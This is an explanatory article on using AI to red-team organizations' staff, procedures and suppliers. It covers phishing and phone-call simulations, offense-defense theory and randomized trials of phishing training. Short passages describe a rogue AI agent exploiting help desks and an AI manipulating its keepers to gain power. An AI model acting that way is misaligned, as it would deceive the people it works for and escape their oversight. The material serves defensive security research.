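# Automated red-teaming of organizations: using AI to test people, procedures and suppliers

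## Testing people, procedures and suppliers as well as software

Red-teaming means attacking an organization with its permission so that it can fix its weaknesses before a real attacker finds them. Testers focus much of this work on computer systems. An intruder can also get in by deceiving an employee, exploiting a weak procedure or going through a supplier, so a thorough test covers those routes too. Automated red-teaming uses software for part of this work, and lately artificial intelligence (AI), which can write a deceptive message, speak on the phone or decide whom to approach next.

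Automated red-teaming also matters for AI safety. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes many steps on its own, using tools such as email, a browser or code. A rogue agent, one that pursues aims or uses means its operators did not authorize, could exploit the same help desks and approval steps that human fraudsters exploit now. Defenders want to use AI to find those weaknesses first, but the AI might miss them, or people might not fix them in time.

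### Tests and audits

A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system or organization within an agreed scope. *CHECK penetration testing*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it to a medical check-up meant to catch high blood pressure while it is still treatable.

In a 2022 glossary definition, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a *red team* as a group of people authorized to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an enterprise. The team aims to improve security by demonstrating what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. An AI system doing the same job stretches the phrase "a group of people".

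The terms "penetration test" and "red team exercise" overlap, and many firms use them loosely. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for federal agencies, treats a red team exercise as the wider of the two. A penetration test may take place mostly in a laboratory, on one system, while a red team exercise happens under real-world conditions and targets the work the organization exists to do. It may include social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring someone into giving access, information or approval, by email, by telephone or in person.

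Auditors mostly read documents to check that a rule exists, that it meets the standard and that the records show people following it, whereas testers try to get round the rule. NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, still the source of much of the field's vocabulary, separates "examination" (reviewing documents, settings and logs) from "testing" (running a system or procedure and comparing the actual result with the expected one). According to NIST, testing can give the more accurate picture, but it is intrusive, its scope is often narrow, and testers have a time limit that attackers don't. It is also less likely than examination to reveal weaknesses in policy, so finding faults in procedures requires reading them as well as testing them.

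Cost has shaped how organizations use these tests. NIST describes penetration testing as labour-intensive and suggests that once a year may be enough. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* repeats NCSC guidance that compares a penetration test to an outside financial audit. The test confirms that the organization's own way of finding weaknesses works, and should not be the main way of finding them. This advice makes sense while skilled testers are scarce. If AI makes each attempt much cheaper, testing could become the main way of finding weaknesses.

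### Four surfaces beyond code

Security specialists call anything an attacker can exploit a "surface", and four surfaces lie outside the code. NIST's guide already lists people and procedures, as well as computers and networks, among the things an organization can assess.

People are the most familiar subject of these tests. An employee receives a message that seems to come from a colleague, and either opens the link or tells the security team. Fraudulent messages of this kind are called phishing, or spear phishing when they target one particular person. The same deception by live voice is called vishing. The story that gets the reader to act is the lure. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations, called phishing simulations, to see who falls for them.

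Procedures are the steps an office follows. The standard example, which NIST also uses, is the help desk that resets a forgotten password for a caller who may not own the account. The procedure itself can be at fault. If the script asks only for facts a stranger could look up, a clerk who follows it perfectly will reset the password for the stranger.

Suppliers often have access to their clients' systems and data, and some have keys to their buildings. A small payroll firm, for example, may keep bank details for hundreds of client companies and logins to some of their systems. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches an organization through such a supplier or through software the organization depends on.

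Decision points are the steps at which a person or office approves a request, makes a payment, hires someone, lets someone in or resets an account. For example, a finance manager releases a payment to a new bank account, or a programmer accepts a stranger's change to the code of widely used software. One mistaken approval at such a point can do more harm than many careless clicks elsewhere.

These surfaces overlap in practice. A call to an outsourced help desk reaches a supplier's employee, who follows a procedure and makes a decision. Distinguishing the surfaces is still useful because they need different fixes. Training might help the clerk, but a flawed script has to be rewritten, a supplier's weakness may need a new contract, and a payment step may need a second approver.

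### The life of an authorized test

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether outsiders can get a staff password from its help desk. Following NIST's general advice, it would begin with a written plan that sets the scope. The plan would include the help desk but exclude the emergency lines and any system too critical to risk. It would also set out who may carry out the test, how they will handle the data they collect and what happens if something goes wrong.

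Next, senior management consents on the organization's behalf by approving the plan in writing, preferably with lawyers involved. If another company owns part of the network, NIST expects that company to agree in writing too, and by the same reasoning, so should a contractor that runs the help desk. The individual clerks usually aren't told about the test, because NIST observes that people who expect an assessment sometimes tighten their systems for its duration and then undo the changes. The final terms, called rules of engagement, also permit acts that the hospital's policies would normally forbid.

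Then the testers make their attempts and log each one. A few people at the hospital know about the exercise, so they can prevent a false report to outside authorities if a clerk raises the alarm. If the testers find a real intruder, they stop work on the affected systems and alert the hospital.

The test report lists both what worked and what did not, as NIST recommends. NIST also warns that social engineering results should be used to improve the organization's security, not to single out individuals. An analyst then looks for the root cause. If three clerks each gave away a password, the cause might be poor training, a script with no real identity check, or a call-time target that penalizes anyone who stops to verify. The hospital fixes the cause, and the testers try again to see whether the fix works.

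Retesting is easy to skip because the work already feels finished once the report is written. Some regulators oversee repairs. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the 2024 guide to the UK's scheme for financial firms, describes a process whose last step is the regulator supervising the firm's repair plan.

### Three degrees of automation

In the simplest form of automation, a security officer picks a message template from a library and chooses the recipients and a date. The software then sends the message and counts the clicks. Every employee in the group may get the same text.

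With a language model, the software can also write the message and tailor it to a department or one person. A human still decides whom to test, when, and what to do with the result.

An AI agent takes over those choices. It selects a target, picks an approach, observes the response and adjusts its next attempt. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in security, traces this ability to developments since 2020 that let language models look up information and use tools, and so act over many steps.

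Sellers use the word "agent" loosely. Eyal Benishti, chief executive of the email security company IRONSCALES, told MSSP Alert that much of what the industry calls "agentic" is ordinary automation that follows a predetermined path. Benishti was promoting a rival product at the time, but his remark suggests testing whether a system's next step depends on what it found in the last one.

By that test, several products on sale in 2026 are agents, if the vendors' claims described here are accurate. KnowBe4 (2026), a large seller of staff training, announced a system in February that creates and schedules phishing tests for each employee and adapts them to that person's record "without human intervention". Administrators set limits in advance through what the company calls Plans. The security company Doppel launched a similar service in the summer. Tarre (2026), in *Doppel launches AI email security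 & human risk service*, reports that customers state their goals and guardrails once, after which the AI designs, runs and adjusts the programme. IRONSCALES sells two agents. One gathers public information about a company, as an attacker would, and uses it to strengthen the email filter. The other builds a simulation for each employee in their own language. In October Cimento advertised a tool that chooses the audience and builds the message from a one-sentence request.

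Simulated attacks on staff have spread from email to phone calls. In July, KnowBe4 added simulated calls that use local numbers and multi-stage scenarios (Tarre, 2026, *KnowBe4 launches vishing simulations for staff training*). Employers have tested staff by phone much less often than by email, so many have little data on how their staff respond to calls.

KnowBe4, Doppel and IRONSCALES present these products as tests of employees or of email filters. In these announcements, none of them claims to test a supplier's staff or the step at which someone approves a payment. Commercial automation has advanced furthest in testing employees and email filters, where results were already easiest to measure.

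The always-on products also fit poorly into an authorized test, which has a fixed scope and an end. A bounded service, meaning an AI system with one defined task, limited access and a fixed end, would fit better than a programme that keeps revising itself under guardrails set months ago. Security Boulevard's *IRONSCALES Adds Three AI Agents Trained to Automate Cybersecurity Tasks* advises security teams to review agents' recommendations before acting on them, but a customer who buys the product to save staff time has a reason to skip that review.

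### What a test measures

The usual measure is the failure rate, the share of recipients who comply with the simulated attack, most often by clicking a link. It is easy to count but can be misread, because a more convincing message raises it even if the staff have not changed. This makes campaigns with different messages hard to compare, especially when an agent adjusts the difficulty for each employee.

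A low failure rate can also be misleading, because an attacker may need only one click. Suppose each of *n* recipients clicks with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one clicks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 200 recipients, halving the failure rate from 2% to 1% only lowers that chance from about 98% to about 87%.

For this reason many testers look at the report rate, the share of recipients who tell the security team, and at the time to detection, the time from the start of an attack until defenders notice it. One early report can let the team remove the message from every other inbox. Chekuri's *Social Engineering Penetration Testing Guide*, written for a security vendor, ranks the report rate and the average time to report above the click rate. A click rate alone also doesn't show whether defenders detected a successful attack. Humanativa's *Red Teaming*,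 a page by another security firm, includes that distinction in its four outcomes for each attempt: the defenders prevent it, they remediate it, it succeeds but they detect it, or it succeeds and nobody notices.

Human testers make only a handful of attempts on a help desk or decision point. One success proves that a weakness exists, but a few failures don't show that attacks rarely succeed. If ten independent attempts on a help desk all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After a hundred failures, that upper limit drops to about 3%. This is perhaps the plainest statistical argument for automation, though a real help desk would probably notice the attempts long before the hundredth call, and they would then no longer be independent.

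All of these figures describe a weakness. To reduce the risk, someone has to repair the fault, the repair has to pass a retest, and real attacks have to succeed less often afterwards. Tarre cites Verizon's finding that employees were 40% more likely to fall for simulated phone attacks than for simulated phishing emails, but this does not show that testing them by phone makes them less likely to be fooled. KnowBe4 claims that its agent "reduces organizational risk", but the announcement contains no measurement of any reduction. Townsend (2026), in *Social Engineering Detection Moves Into the Live Conversation*, reports that companies are spending heavily on awareness training with little evidence that it works against social engineering. Better evidence would come from comparing staff who went through the tests and training with similar staff who did not, and ideally from counting real incidents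 as well as simulated clicks.

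## The argument for searching first, and the conditions it depends on

The case for using AI to search an organization for weaknesses before an attacker does comes from writers concerned with larger problems, such as an AI taking over the world or loopholes in national tax law. It needs some adapting to apply to smaller targets like help desks.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how an AI far more capable than people could gain power if it started out only as software. It might talk its keeper into giving it an internet connection, recruit human helpers, or persuade a government to adopt its plan. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the book's chapter on this question, lists social manipulation among the "superpowers" most useful to an AI seeking control, along with strategizing and amplifying its own intelligence.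 Bostrom does not propose testing organizations for this weakness, and the AI in the book is far more persuasive than a fraudster needs to be to get a password reset. Still, the chapter helps explain why a safety researcher would care about a help desk, since securing an organization's computers does not stop an attacker from manipulating the people who can grant access to them.

Drexler points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that Bostrom's superpowers are relative. An AI has one only if it holds an effective monopoly on the skill. An AI that excelled at manipulation would lose much of its advantage if the people it approached had equally good AI helping them and had prepared in advance.

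Drexler would make those preparations with AI systems that work as bounded services. A translation system, the standard example, takes in text, returns text and then stops. It could draw on enormous knowledge without pursuing any plans of its own. Drexler expects that such services, some of them better than any human, can exist before equally capable agents with open-ended goals do. In that interval, which Drexler calls a time for "unopposed preparation", AI red teams could design attacks and AI "blue teams" could design defences with no hostile agent to interfere. The designers would set up simulated contests under conditions that favour the attackers, but give the defenders far greater resources, to learn what it takes to block an attack with a wide margin of safety.

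The plan does not transfer directly to a company. Drexler calls it "only an abstract sketch", and his concern is physical security: what dangerous equipment an untrustworthy actor might control and how to stop its use. A company also has to prepare while under attack, since human fraudsters are already calling its help desk. Agents and bounded services are developing side by side, so defenders can't count on a long quiet period in which to prepare.

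The idea of searching written rules comes from *The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021), which extends the word "hack" from computers to any system of rules. A hack in this sense is something the system allows but its designers neither intended nor foresaw. Tax loopholes are hacks, and Schneier also counts social engineering, which exploits trust and authority more than computers. An AI that searched the tax code might find hundreds or thousands of new loopholes, while the institutions that close them work at a human pace.

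Defenders can run the same search. A software company could search its own code before release, and a legislator, journalist or watchdog could search the text of a bill. Schneier expects the defence to win in the end for both code and tax law, after a dangerous transition in which old code and old laws remain open to attack. He makes no forecast for AI in general. Five years after his essay, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still treats the balance between attack and defence as uncertain, and as partly dependent on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards.

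The optimistic half of Schneier's argument depends on searching for weaknesses before release. Most of what a company would want to test, such as its staff, scripts and supplier contracts, is already in use. The optimistic case therefore applies only when the company builds something new and tests it before use, such as a payment procedure tested before the first payment goes through. For everything else, the company is in the dangerous transition that Schneier describes.

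### Finding what an attacker would find

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, studied a neighbouring problem: whether publishing AI research that criminals could misuse helps attackers or defenders more. Their framework asks, among other things, whether attackers would discover the same thing anyway, whether a fix exists and how much it costs to spread. An organization deciding whether to search itself faces similar questions. Searching first helps under four conditions:

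1. The search finds what an attacker would find.
2. The organization can repair the weakness.
3. The repair is faster than the exploitation.
4. The findings do not leak.

Software meets the first condition unusually well because defenders can copy a program and attack the copy a million times without hurting anyone. With a help desk, they have no copy to attack and can make only a few live test calls, because the clerks soon notice them.

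Defenders have inside access to make up for this. A company can give its AI the help-desk script, the approval limits, the supplier contracts and the record of past mistakes, and it can ask staff what they do when the script doesn't fit. An outsider has to guess at most of this, and risks discovery with every probing call. Reading all of this material together can reveal weaknesses that no single document contains. Schneier gives the example of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a corporate tax arrangement that relied on the interaction of several countries' laws. The equivalent in a company might be two offices that each assume the other has checked a caller's identity.

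In 2021, Schneier thought ambiguity would protect human systems for a while, because an AI needed its rules and goals in a form that a computer could process. Language models have since removed much of that protection, because they can read a vaguely worded approval policy as written. An attacker's model can do the same if the policy leaks.

However, documents describe the official procedure, so they may not reveal what a tired clerk does late on a Friday, which an attacker would exploit. Authorized testers also won't bribe the clerk or threaten the clerk's family, as criminals might, so a test can't show how the office would respond to either.

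According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI has so far mostly sped up or enlarged existing kinds of attack. This is some evidence in the defenders' favour, because they will know roughly what to look for if that pattern continues. But they still have to find nearly every weakness, and a search that has a 90% chance of finding each of ten independent weaknesses will miss at least one about 65% of the time.

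### Repairing the weakness

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosing software flaws tends to help the defence because engineers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Some operating systems also come with mathematical proofs of their security guarantees, as Drexler points out, but no one can offer such a proof for how a receptionist will behave.

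Shevlane and Dafoe argue that social weaknesses are, on average, harder to patch than software flaws. They cite a case in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognize each other by voice. This habit is useful and very deeply ingrained, so a company can't just tell its staff to stop.

An organization can change what a voice is allowed to authorize. If the finance office has to call back on a number already on file before it pays, a perfect imitation is no longer enough. This makes the company harder to rob, even though its employees are as easy to fool as before. So the objection that people can't be patched is true but weaker than it sounds, provided the organization controls the step where the weakness occurs.

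Some procedures are much easier to change than others. *Prepare for AI Hackers* (Oberhaus, 2023) reports Schneier's view that human systems change much more slowly than software, which is plainly right for tax law. Schneier notes that it can even be unclear whether the legislature, the courts or the tax authority should close a loophole. A company can usually change its own procedures more easily. The manager of a help desk, for example, could rewrite its script in an afternoon. A supplier's procedures are harder for a client to change, because the client may have to wait until the contract is up for renewal, and the supplier may have other clients who prefer the existing procedures.

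Staff turnover is another reason to change procedures rather than train people. Suppose a fifth of the staff leave each year. Three years after a training course, about half of the people who took it will have left, and those who remain may have forgotten some of it. A call-back rule applies to new employees from their first day, although it can also weaken if busy people start skipping it and nobody checks.

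### Repairing it in time

Let *D* be the number of days the defender needs to find a weakness, *R* the days needed to repair it, and *A* the days an attacker needs to find and exploit it. If the defender and attacker start at the same time, the defender's search protects the organization when *D* + *R* < *A*.

AI shortens *D* and *A*, but it shortens *R* much less when the repair consists of meetings, contract talks and retraining. Suppose a company needs 10 days to find a flaw and 60 to repair it, and an attacker needs 100. The company finishes with 30 days to spare. If AI makes both searches ten times faster and the repair takes as long as before, the company finds the flaw on day 1 and repairs it by day 61, but the attacker is ready on day 10. The same speedup for both sides therefore leaves the flaw open to attack for 51 days.

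The same effect occurs in software, but it is much smaller when patches install automatically overnight. For a procedure, an organization can gain time by suspending the weak step while it works on a permanent repair. Stopping password resets by phone for a week, for example, is unpopular but quick. The organization can also start earlier. If defenders in the example got the faster search tool 60 days before attackers did, the company would finish on day 61 and the attacker would be ready on day 70. This is the practical case for giving defenders early access to powerful systems, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions restricting certain products to vetted organizations in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity. A head start helps little, though, unless the company uses it to make repairs.

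### Keeping the findings private

A finished search produces a list of ways to attack the organization. How much harm a leak of that list would do depends on whether attackers would have found the same attacks anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession". This puts the first condition in some tension with the fourth. If the search finds only what any fraudster would try, fraudsters would learn little from a leak. But an AI that reads ten thousand internal documents may find weaknesses no outsider would have discovered, and the list is then a new danger until the organization fixes them.

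A leak most helps attackers who can exploit a weakness but could not have found it themselves. For some software flaws this group is fairly small, because exploiting them takes skill. The group is larger when the weakness can be exploited with a phone call, which almost anyone can make.

A leaked finding normally loses its value once the weakness is fixed, as with a patched program. But a list of which employees fall for which lures stays useful to an attacker for as long as those people work there. This is another reason, besides fairness, to follow NIST's advice against singling out individuals in test results.

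Even more is at stake when many organizations share a procedure. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy would have been for owners across the world to replace their master-key systems by hand. An outsourced help desk that uses one script for fifty clients creates a similar problem. A weakness found in a test for one client affects all fifty, but that client may have no right to tell the others.

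The searching system can leak as well. An always-on agent with access to email accumulates knowledge of the organization's weaknesses, and that knowledge is available to anyone who takes control of the agent, or to the agent itself if it goes rogue. A bounded service that shuts down after delivering its findings leaves much less to steal, but it will miss weaknesses that appear later, so the organization has to run it again.

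### A calculation with one hundred recipients

A small calculation shows how much the choice of repair can matter. An attacker emails 100 employees, any one of whom could start a payment to a fraudulent account. If each of them fails independently with probability *p*, the formula used earlier for clicks gives an 87% chance of at least one failure at *p* = 2%. If training halves the failure rate to 1%, the chance is still 63%. (Whether training achieves anything like that is a question for field trials.)

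Next, the company adds a second, independent check to every payment, and the check misses 5% of fraudulent requests. Each email now succeeds with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. To match that by training alone, the company would have to cut the failure rate across a hundred people from 2% to 0.1%.

More generally, if the second check misses a share *m* of the requests that have already fooled someone, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *pm*)^100.

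| Second check | Chance of a success at *p* = 2% | Chance of a success at *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 63% |
| Misses 5% of the requests that reach it | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Misses 50% of the requests that reach it | 63% | 39% |

The table supports repairing the procedure over training individuals. Even a second check that misses half of what reaches it reduces risk as much as halving everyone's failure rate. Once the check is in place, training still roughly halves the remaining risk. The formula leaves out the delay that the check adds to honest payments, which gives people a reason to look for a way round it.

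The independence assumption is weakest in three places. The first is among the recipients, because colleagues share habits and deadlines, so a lure that fools one of them is more likely to fool another. Suppose half of all lures fool 4% of recipients and the other half fool nobody. The average failure rate is still 2%, but the chance that a randomly chosen lure catches at least one of the 100 recipients falls from 87% to about 49%. This drop offers little protection against an attacker who can learn which lures work, because each of those catches at least one recipient 98% of the time. Dependence can also help the defence, when the first person to spot the message warns everybody else.

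Repetition is another problem. The 9.5% applies to a single campaign. If the attacker runs ten like it and nobody reacts, the chance of at least one success climbs back to 63%. AI makes extra campaigns easy to run, so the second check protects the company for long only if someone notices the failed attempts and acts on them.

The check may be the least independent part. A second approver who looks at the same forged invoice, or who signs because a trusted colleague already has, will tend to make the same mistake. The check may catch 95% of all fraudulent requests but only half of those good enough to fool the first approver, which moves the company from the middle row of the table to the bottom one. Calling the supplier on a number already on file is a better check than another signature, because it brings in information the attacker did not supply. Testers have to measure the second check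 on requests that have already got past the first approver to find out which row applies.

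## Field trials of phishing simulations at work

Employers commonly combine phishing simulations with embedded training, which teaches employees at the moment they fail a test. Someone who clicks the link in a simulated email lands on a page that explains the mistake and gives advice. The calculation with one hundred recipients assumed that training could halve the failure rate. Researchers have tested similar assumptions in several large workplaces and usually found that training achieves much less.

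### The UC San Diego Health trial

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) report the largest of the randomized trials. They analysed eight months of simulations in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian medical centre, involving 19,789 employees, from doctors and nurses to finance and IT staff. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten, and failed by clicking the link.

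The hospital randomly assigned every employee to one of five groups of roughly 3,950 people. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw only a "page not found" error. In the other four, they saw a training page. The page was either fixed text or a series of questions, and its advice was either general or about the email that had fooled them. The hospital also varied the order in which employees received the lures, so that the effect of an easy-to-spot lure in a given month would not be mistaken for an effect of training.

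Averaged over the ten lures, the control group failed 13.8% of the time and the trained groups 12.0%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. After adjustment for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, the odds of failing were 9.5% lower in the trained groups (95% confidence interval about 5% to 14%). The effect is probably real, but it amounts to about one fewer click per 59 messages. If an attacker sends a lure of average strength to 20 people who decide independently, at least one clicks 95% of the time without the training and 92% with it.

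The average also hides large differences between lures.

| Subject of the simulated email | Failure rate, control group | Failure rates, four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Account suspended | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Password stolen | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Speeding fine | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| New vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

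Training cut failures on the stolen-password email by about two-thirds, but few people fell for that email even without training. It made no visible difference on the vacation-policy email, which fooled nearly a third of its readers. Across all recipients, the failure rate ranged from 1.8% for the weakest lure to 30.8% for the strongest. This 29-point gap is about 17 times the effect of training, so an attacker can raise the failure rate far more by choosing a good lure than the hospital lowered it by training its staff.

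Failures were also spread widely across staff, so the hospital could not have singled out a fixed group of careless employees for help. About 10% of staff failed in the first month, and by the eighth month 56% had failed at least once, although only 3.5% had failed four times or more. Hundreds of people avoided seven lures in a row and then clicked on the eighth. This is a problem for embedded training, because only employees who click see the training page, and in a typical month that was about one person in ten.

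Ho and colleagues also looked at the hospital's annual security course, which every employee has to take. Employees who had finished it within the past month failed about as often as those who were more than a year behind on it. This evidence is weaker because there was no untrained group to compare with. But if the course taught a skill that fades over a few months, as earlier studies of quiz scores suggest, employees who had taken it recently should have failed less often.

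### Who finishes the training

More than three-quarters of visits to a training page lasted under a minute, and employees closed between 37% and 51% of the pages immediately, depending on the version. They completed only 24% of the sessions. The completion rate was 23% the first time someone saw a training page and 24% after that, so boredom with repeated tests doesn't seem to explain why it was so low. By contrast, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material in one of the laboratory studies that had made embedded training look promising.

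Among employees in the trial who were assigned the question-and-answer version, those who completed at least one session had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who saw it but did not finish. If every employee could get that benefit, training would be much more useful than the headline result implies.

Employees decided for themselves whether to finish the lesson. Those who patiently answered every question about a fake email may also be people who check who sent a real one, and would have done so without the lesson. The 19% would then measure a difference between two kinds of people. Ho and colleagues reply that if finishing were simply a mark of a careful person, employees who completed the fixed-text version should also have done better than those who abandoned it, but they did not.

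That reply only partly resolves the matter, because the interactive version takes more patience to complete. Readers only had to press a button at the bottom of the fixed page to complete it. Employees completed 33% of sessions with the general fixed page and 16% with the general interactive one, so the people who finished the interactive version may have been a more unusual group. Ho and colleagues leave the question open. An employer could answer it by randomly choosing which employees have to finish the exercise.

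### Trials that found harm, and one that found a benefit

Some employers have had worse results than the hospital. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) reports a trial at a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees, and a random half of them saw a voluntary training page if they fell for one. The researchers counted clicks and "dangerous actions", such as typing in a password. The half with the training page committed 2,730 dangerous actions, 27% more than the 2,155 committed by the half without it.

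A follow-up questionnaire suggests why. Of the respondents who remembered the page, 43% agreed that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought that the company had just stopped a real attack. This explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because only 151 of the 1,000 people approached completed the questionnaire.

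Ho and colleagues summarize an older randomized experiment, Caputo and colleagues' *Going Spear Phishing* (2014), in which employees went through three rounds of simulations. Those who saw a fixed training page failed about as often as the control group.

The most favourable results come from a shorter trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), in which Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three simulated phishing emails in six weeks to 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. They tested whether the lesson, the reminder that phishing exists, or the fear of consequences makes embedded training effective. One group got the usual training page. Another got no lesson, only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a further failure would mean compulsory training. Employees in the control group were not told that they had failed.

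Among people who had failed at least once, 10 of 127 in the control group went on to enter their details on all three fake websites, compared with 1 of 151 in the training page group and 2 of 136 in the warning email group. The warning email also reduced clicks more than the training page did. Lain and colleagues conclude that training works as a reminder and that its content adds little, which fits the hospital's finding that few people read it. However, there were few repeat victims, and the warning email contained a threat as well as a reminder, so the trial can't fully separate their effects.

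The researchers also tested some possible improvements. Sending the lesson the next day, when people might have more time, worked about as well as showing it immediately. A box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email made no measurable difference, and neither did compulsory training for people who had failed twice.

If phishing tests help by reminding staff to be careful, the spacing of the tests may explain part of the disagreement between the trials. According to earlier work cited by Lain and colleagues, the effect of an exercise lasts roughly 10 to 30 days. Their own trial sent emails a few weeks apart and found a benefit. The benefit was small in the hospital trial, where emails went out monthly, and absent in the trial that spread eight emails over 15 months. This is a guess based on only three trials, which also differ in many other ways. An employer could use automation to send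 constant reminders cheaply, but staff may come to resent the interruptions.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested training given before a simulated attack. At an American financial technology firm, 6,023 employees watched lectures and took a quiz, 6,026 did the same and then practised on sample emails, and 462 received no training until after the study. Each employee was then sent one simulated phishing email. Neither kind of training made a statistically significant difference to click rates or reporting rates.

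The title overstates the evidence. The control group had only 462 people because the firm needed most staff to complete the course for legal reasons. At a failure rate of around 10%, the difference between trained and untrained staff has a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit of the size found in San Diego. It is still evidence against a large benefit, such as halving the failure rate.

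*Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), an earlier poster by the same researchers, shows how unstable such results can be. It covered about 4,000 employees and concluded that training had an impact, with a reporting rate 37% higher after interactive training than in the control group. The full study of 12,511 employees did not find this effect.

### Why studies without a control group find large benefits

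Companies that sell training report far better results. KnowBe4 (2026) announced in July that a year of consistent training reduces "phishing susceptibility" by 79%, to 4.2%, based on 42 million simulations at 64,000 organizations. The company measures the failure rate before an organization starts its training, after 90 days, and after a year or more.

A fall in that rate could have many causes besides training. The later emails may have been easier, or staff may have learned to recognize the vendor's templates. The most careless employees may have left, and customers who saw no improvement may have stopped using the vendor. An employer that starts a programme after an unusually bad test can expect a better result next time whatever it does. These effects also occur in a control group, so comparing with one removes them from the result.

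KnowBe4's own figures suggest that something besides training affects the rates it reports. Its 2025 report gave a starting rate of 33.1% and a reduction of 86%. Its 2026 figures, a reduction of 79% to 4.2%, imply a starting rate of about 20%. The starting rate describes organizations before they receive the company's training, so the training can't have lowered it. The drop of about 13 points in a year is many times the difference between trained and untrained staff in San Diego.

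Academic studies have had the same problem. Ho and colleagues point to workplace studies in which researchers credited training for a fall in failure rates over successive rounds, but had no untrained group to show whether the rates would have fallen anyway.

Comparing trained with untrained employees inside one company can make training look worse than it is, because embedded training goes to people who clicked, and they tend to click more than others. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied this in the records of 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 employees of an American university between 2016 and 2020. Those who clicked on one simulated email, and so saw the training page, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Someone who ignored how the two groups were formed might conclude that the page doubles the risk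 of clicking.

Hydari and colleagues used statistical methods to separate lasting differences between people from the effect of the click and the page. They estimate that clicking once and seeing the page raises the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. At the low end, lasting differences between employees would account for almost all of the 11-point gap, while at the high end most of it would come from the click and the page. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the data can't show whether the page itself helped or hurt.

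Pistachio, which sells phishing simulations, added to the dispute in September 2026 with *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*. The analysis is often described by its total of 2,473,158 simulated attacks, which the company sent to 1,288 organizations in a year, but its findings are based on the 648 organizations with a complete record, which have 123,692 users. There was no control group.

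Pistachio found that clicks rose for six months and then fell. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*, reports that between the six-month peak and the twelve-month stage, clicks dropped by 27% and users handed over their passwords 41% less often. Half of the messages were hard at both stages, so easier messages do not explain the drop. But the two stages covered overlapping groups of users, not the same people over time. Users at the six-month stage also received more tests, 3.5 each against 2.8 at twelve months. If the 27% refers to clicks per person, fewer tests would account for most of the drop.

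### Grading how hard a lure is

To compare failure rates from different messages, an employer needs to know how convincing each one was. NIST introduced the Phish Scale in 2020 to grade this. A rater counts the message's cues, which are visible signs that something is wrong, such as spelling mistakes, a suspicious web address or odd formatting. The rater also judges premise alignment, meaning how well the story fits what the recipient normally deals with at work. Fewer cues and a closer fit make a message harder to detect.

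Rozema and Davis applied the scale to the nineteen templates in their trial. Two members of the firm's security staff rated each template independently, and a third joined in when they disagreed. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy messages and 15.0% of the hard ones. The trial was the first large test of the scale in a workplace, and it supports using the grades to compare campaigns. The grades are much less informative about individuals. Difficulty explained under 1% of the variation in who clicked, partly because most people don't click on any given message.

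Suppose a company's staff behave exactly like the employees in that trial and never change. If four-fifths of its simulations are hard in the first year and the rest are easy, the failure rate is 13.4%. If it reverses the mix in the second year, the rate falls to 8.6%. The security department could report a 36% improvement even though the staff had learned nothing.

Sorting results by grade removes much of this problem but not all of it, because how well a story fits depends on the workplace. A message about patient records that nurses find hard to recognize as phishing may be easy for a building contractor. Messages on similar themes can also have very different failure rates. In San Diego, the rate was 7.6% for the email about enrolling for benefits and 30.8% for the one about vacation policy, though both appeared to come from human resources.

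Grading becomes more important when software adjusts the difficulty for each employee, as Pistachio recommends. If AI makes hard lures as quick to write as easy ones, the results for hard lures will matter most.

### Staff as a detection system

The same 2022 trial by Lain and colleagues that had poor results for training had more hopeful results for employee reporting. The company had given about 21,000 employees a button in their email program for reporting suspicious messages. Over the 15 months, about 5,800 of them used it to send 18,476 reports, and the rate of reporting did not fall over time. People who used computers for varied office work reported 22% of the simulated emails they received, while shop staff who mostly used one specialized program reported under 8%.

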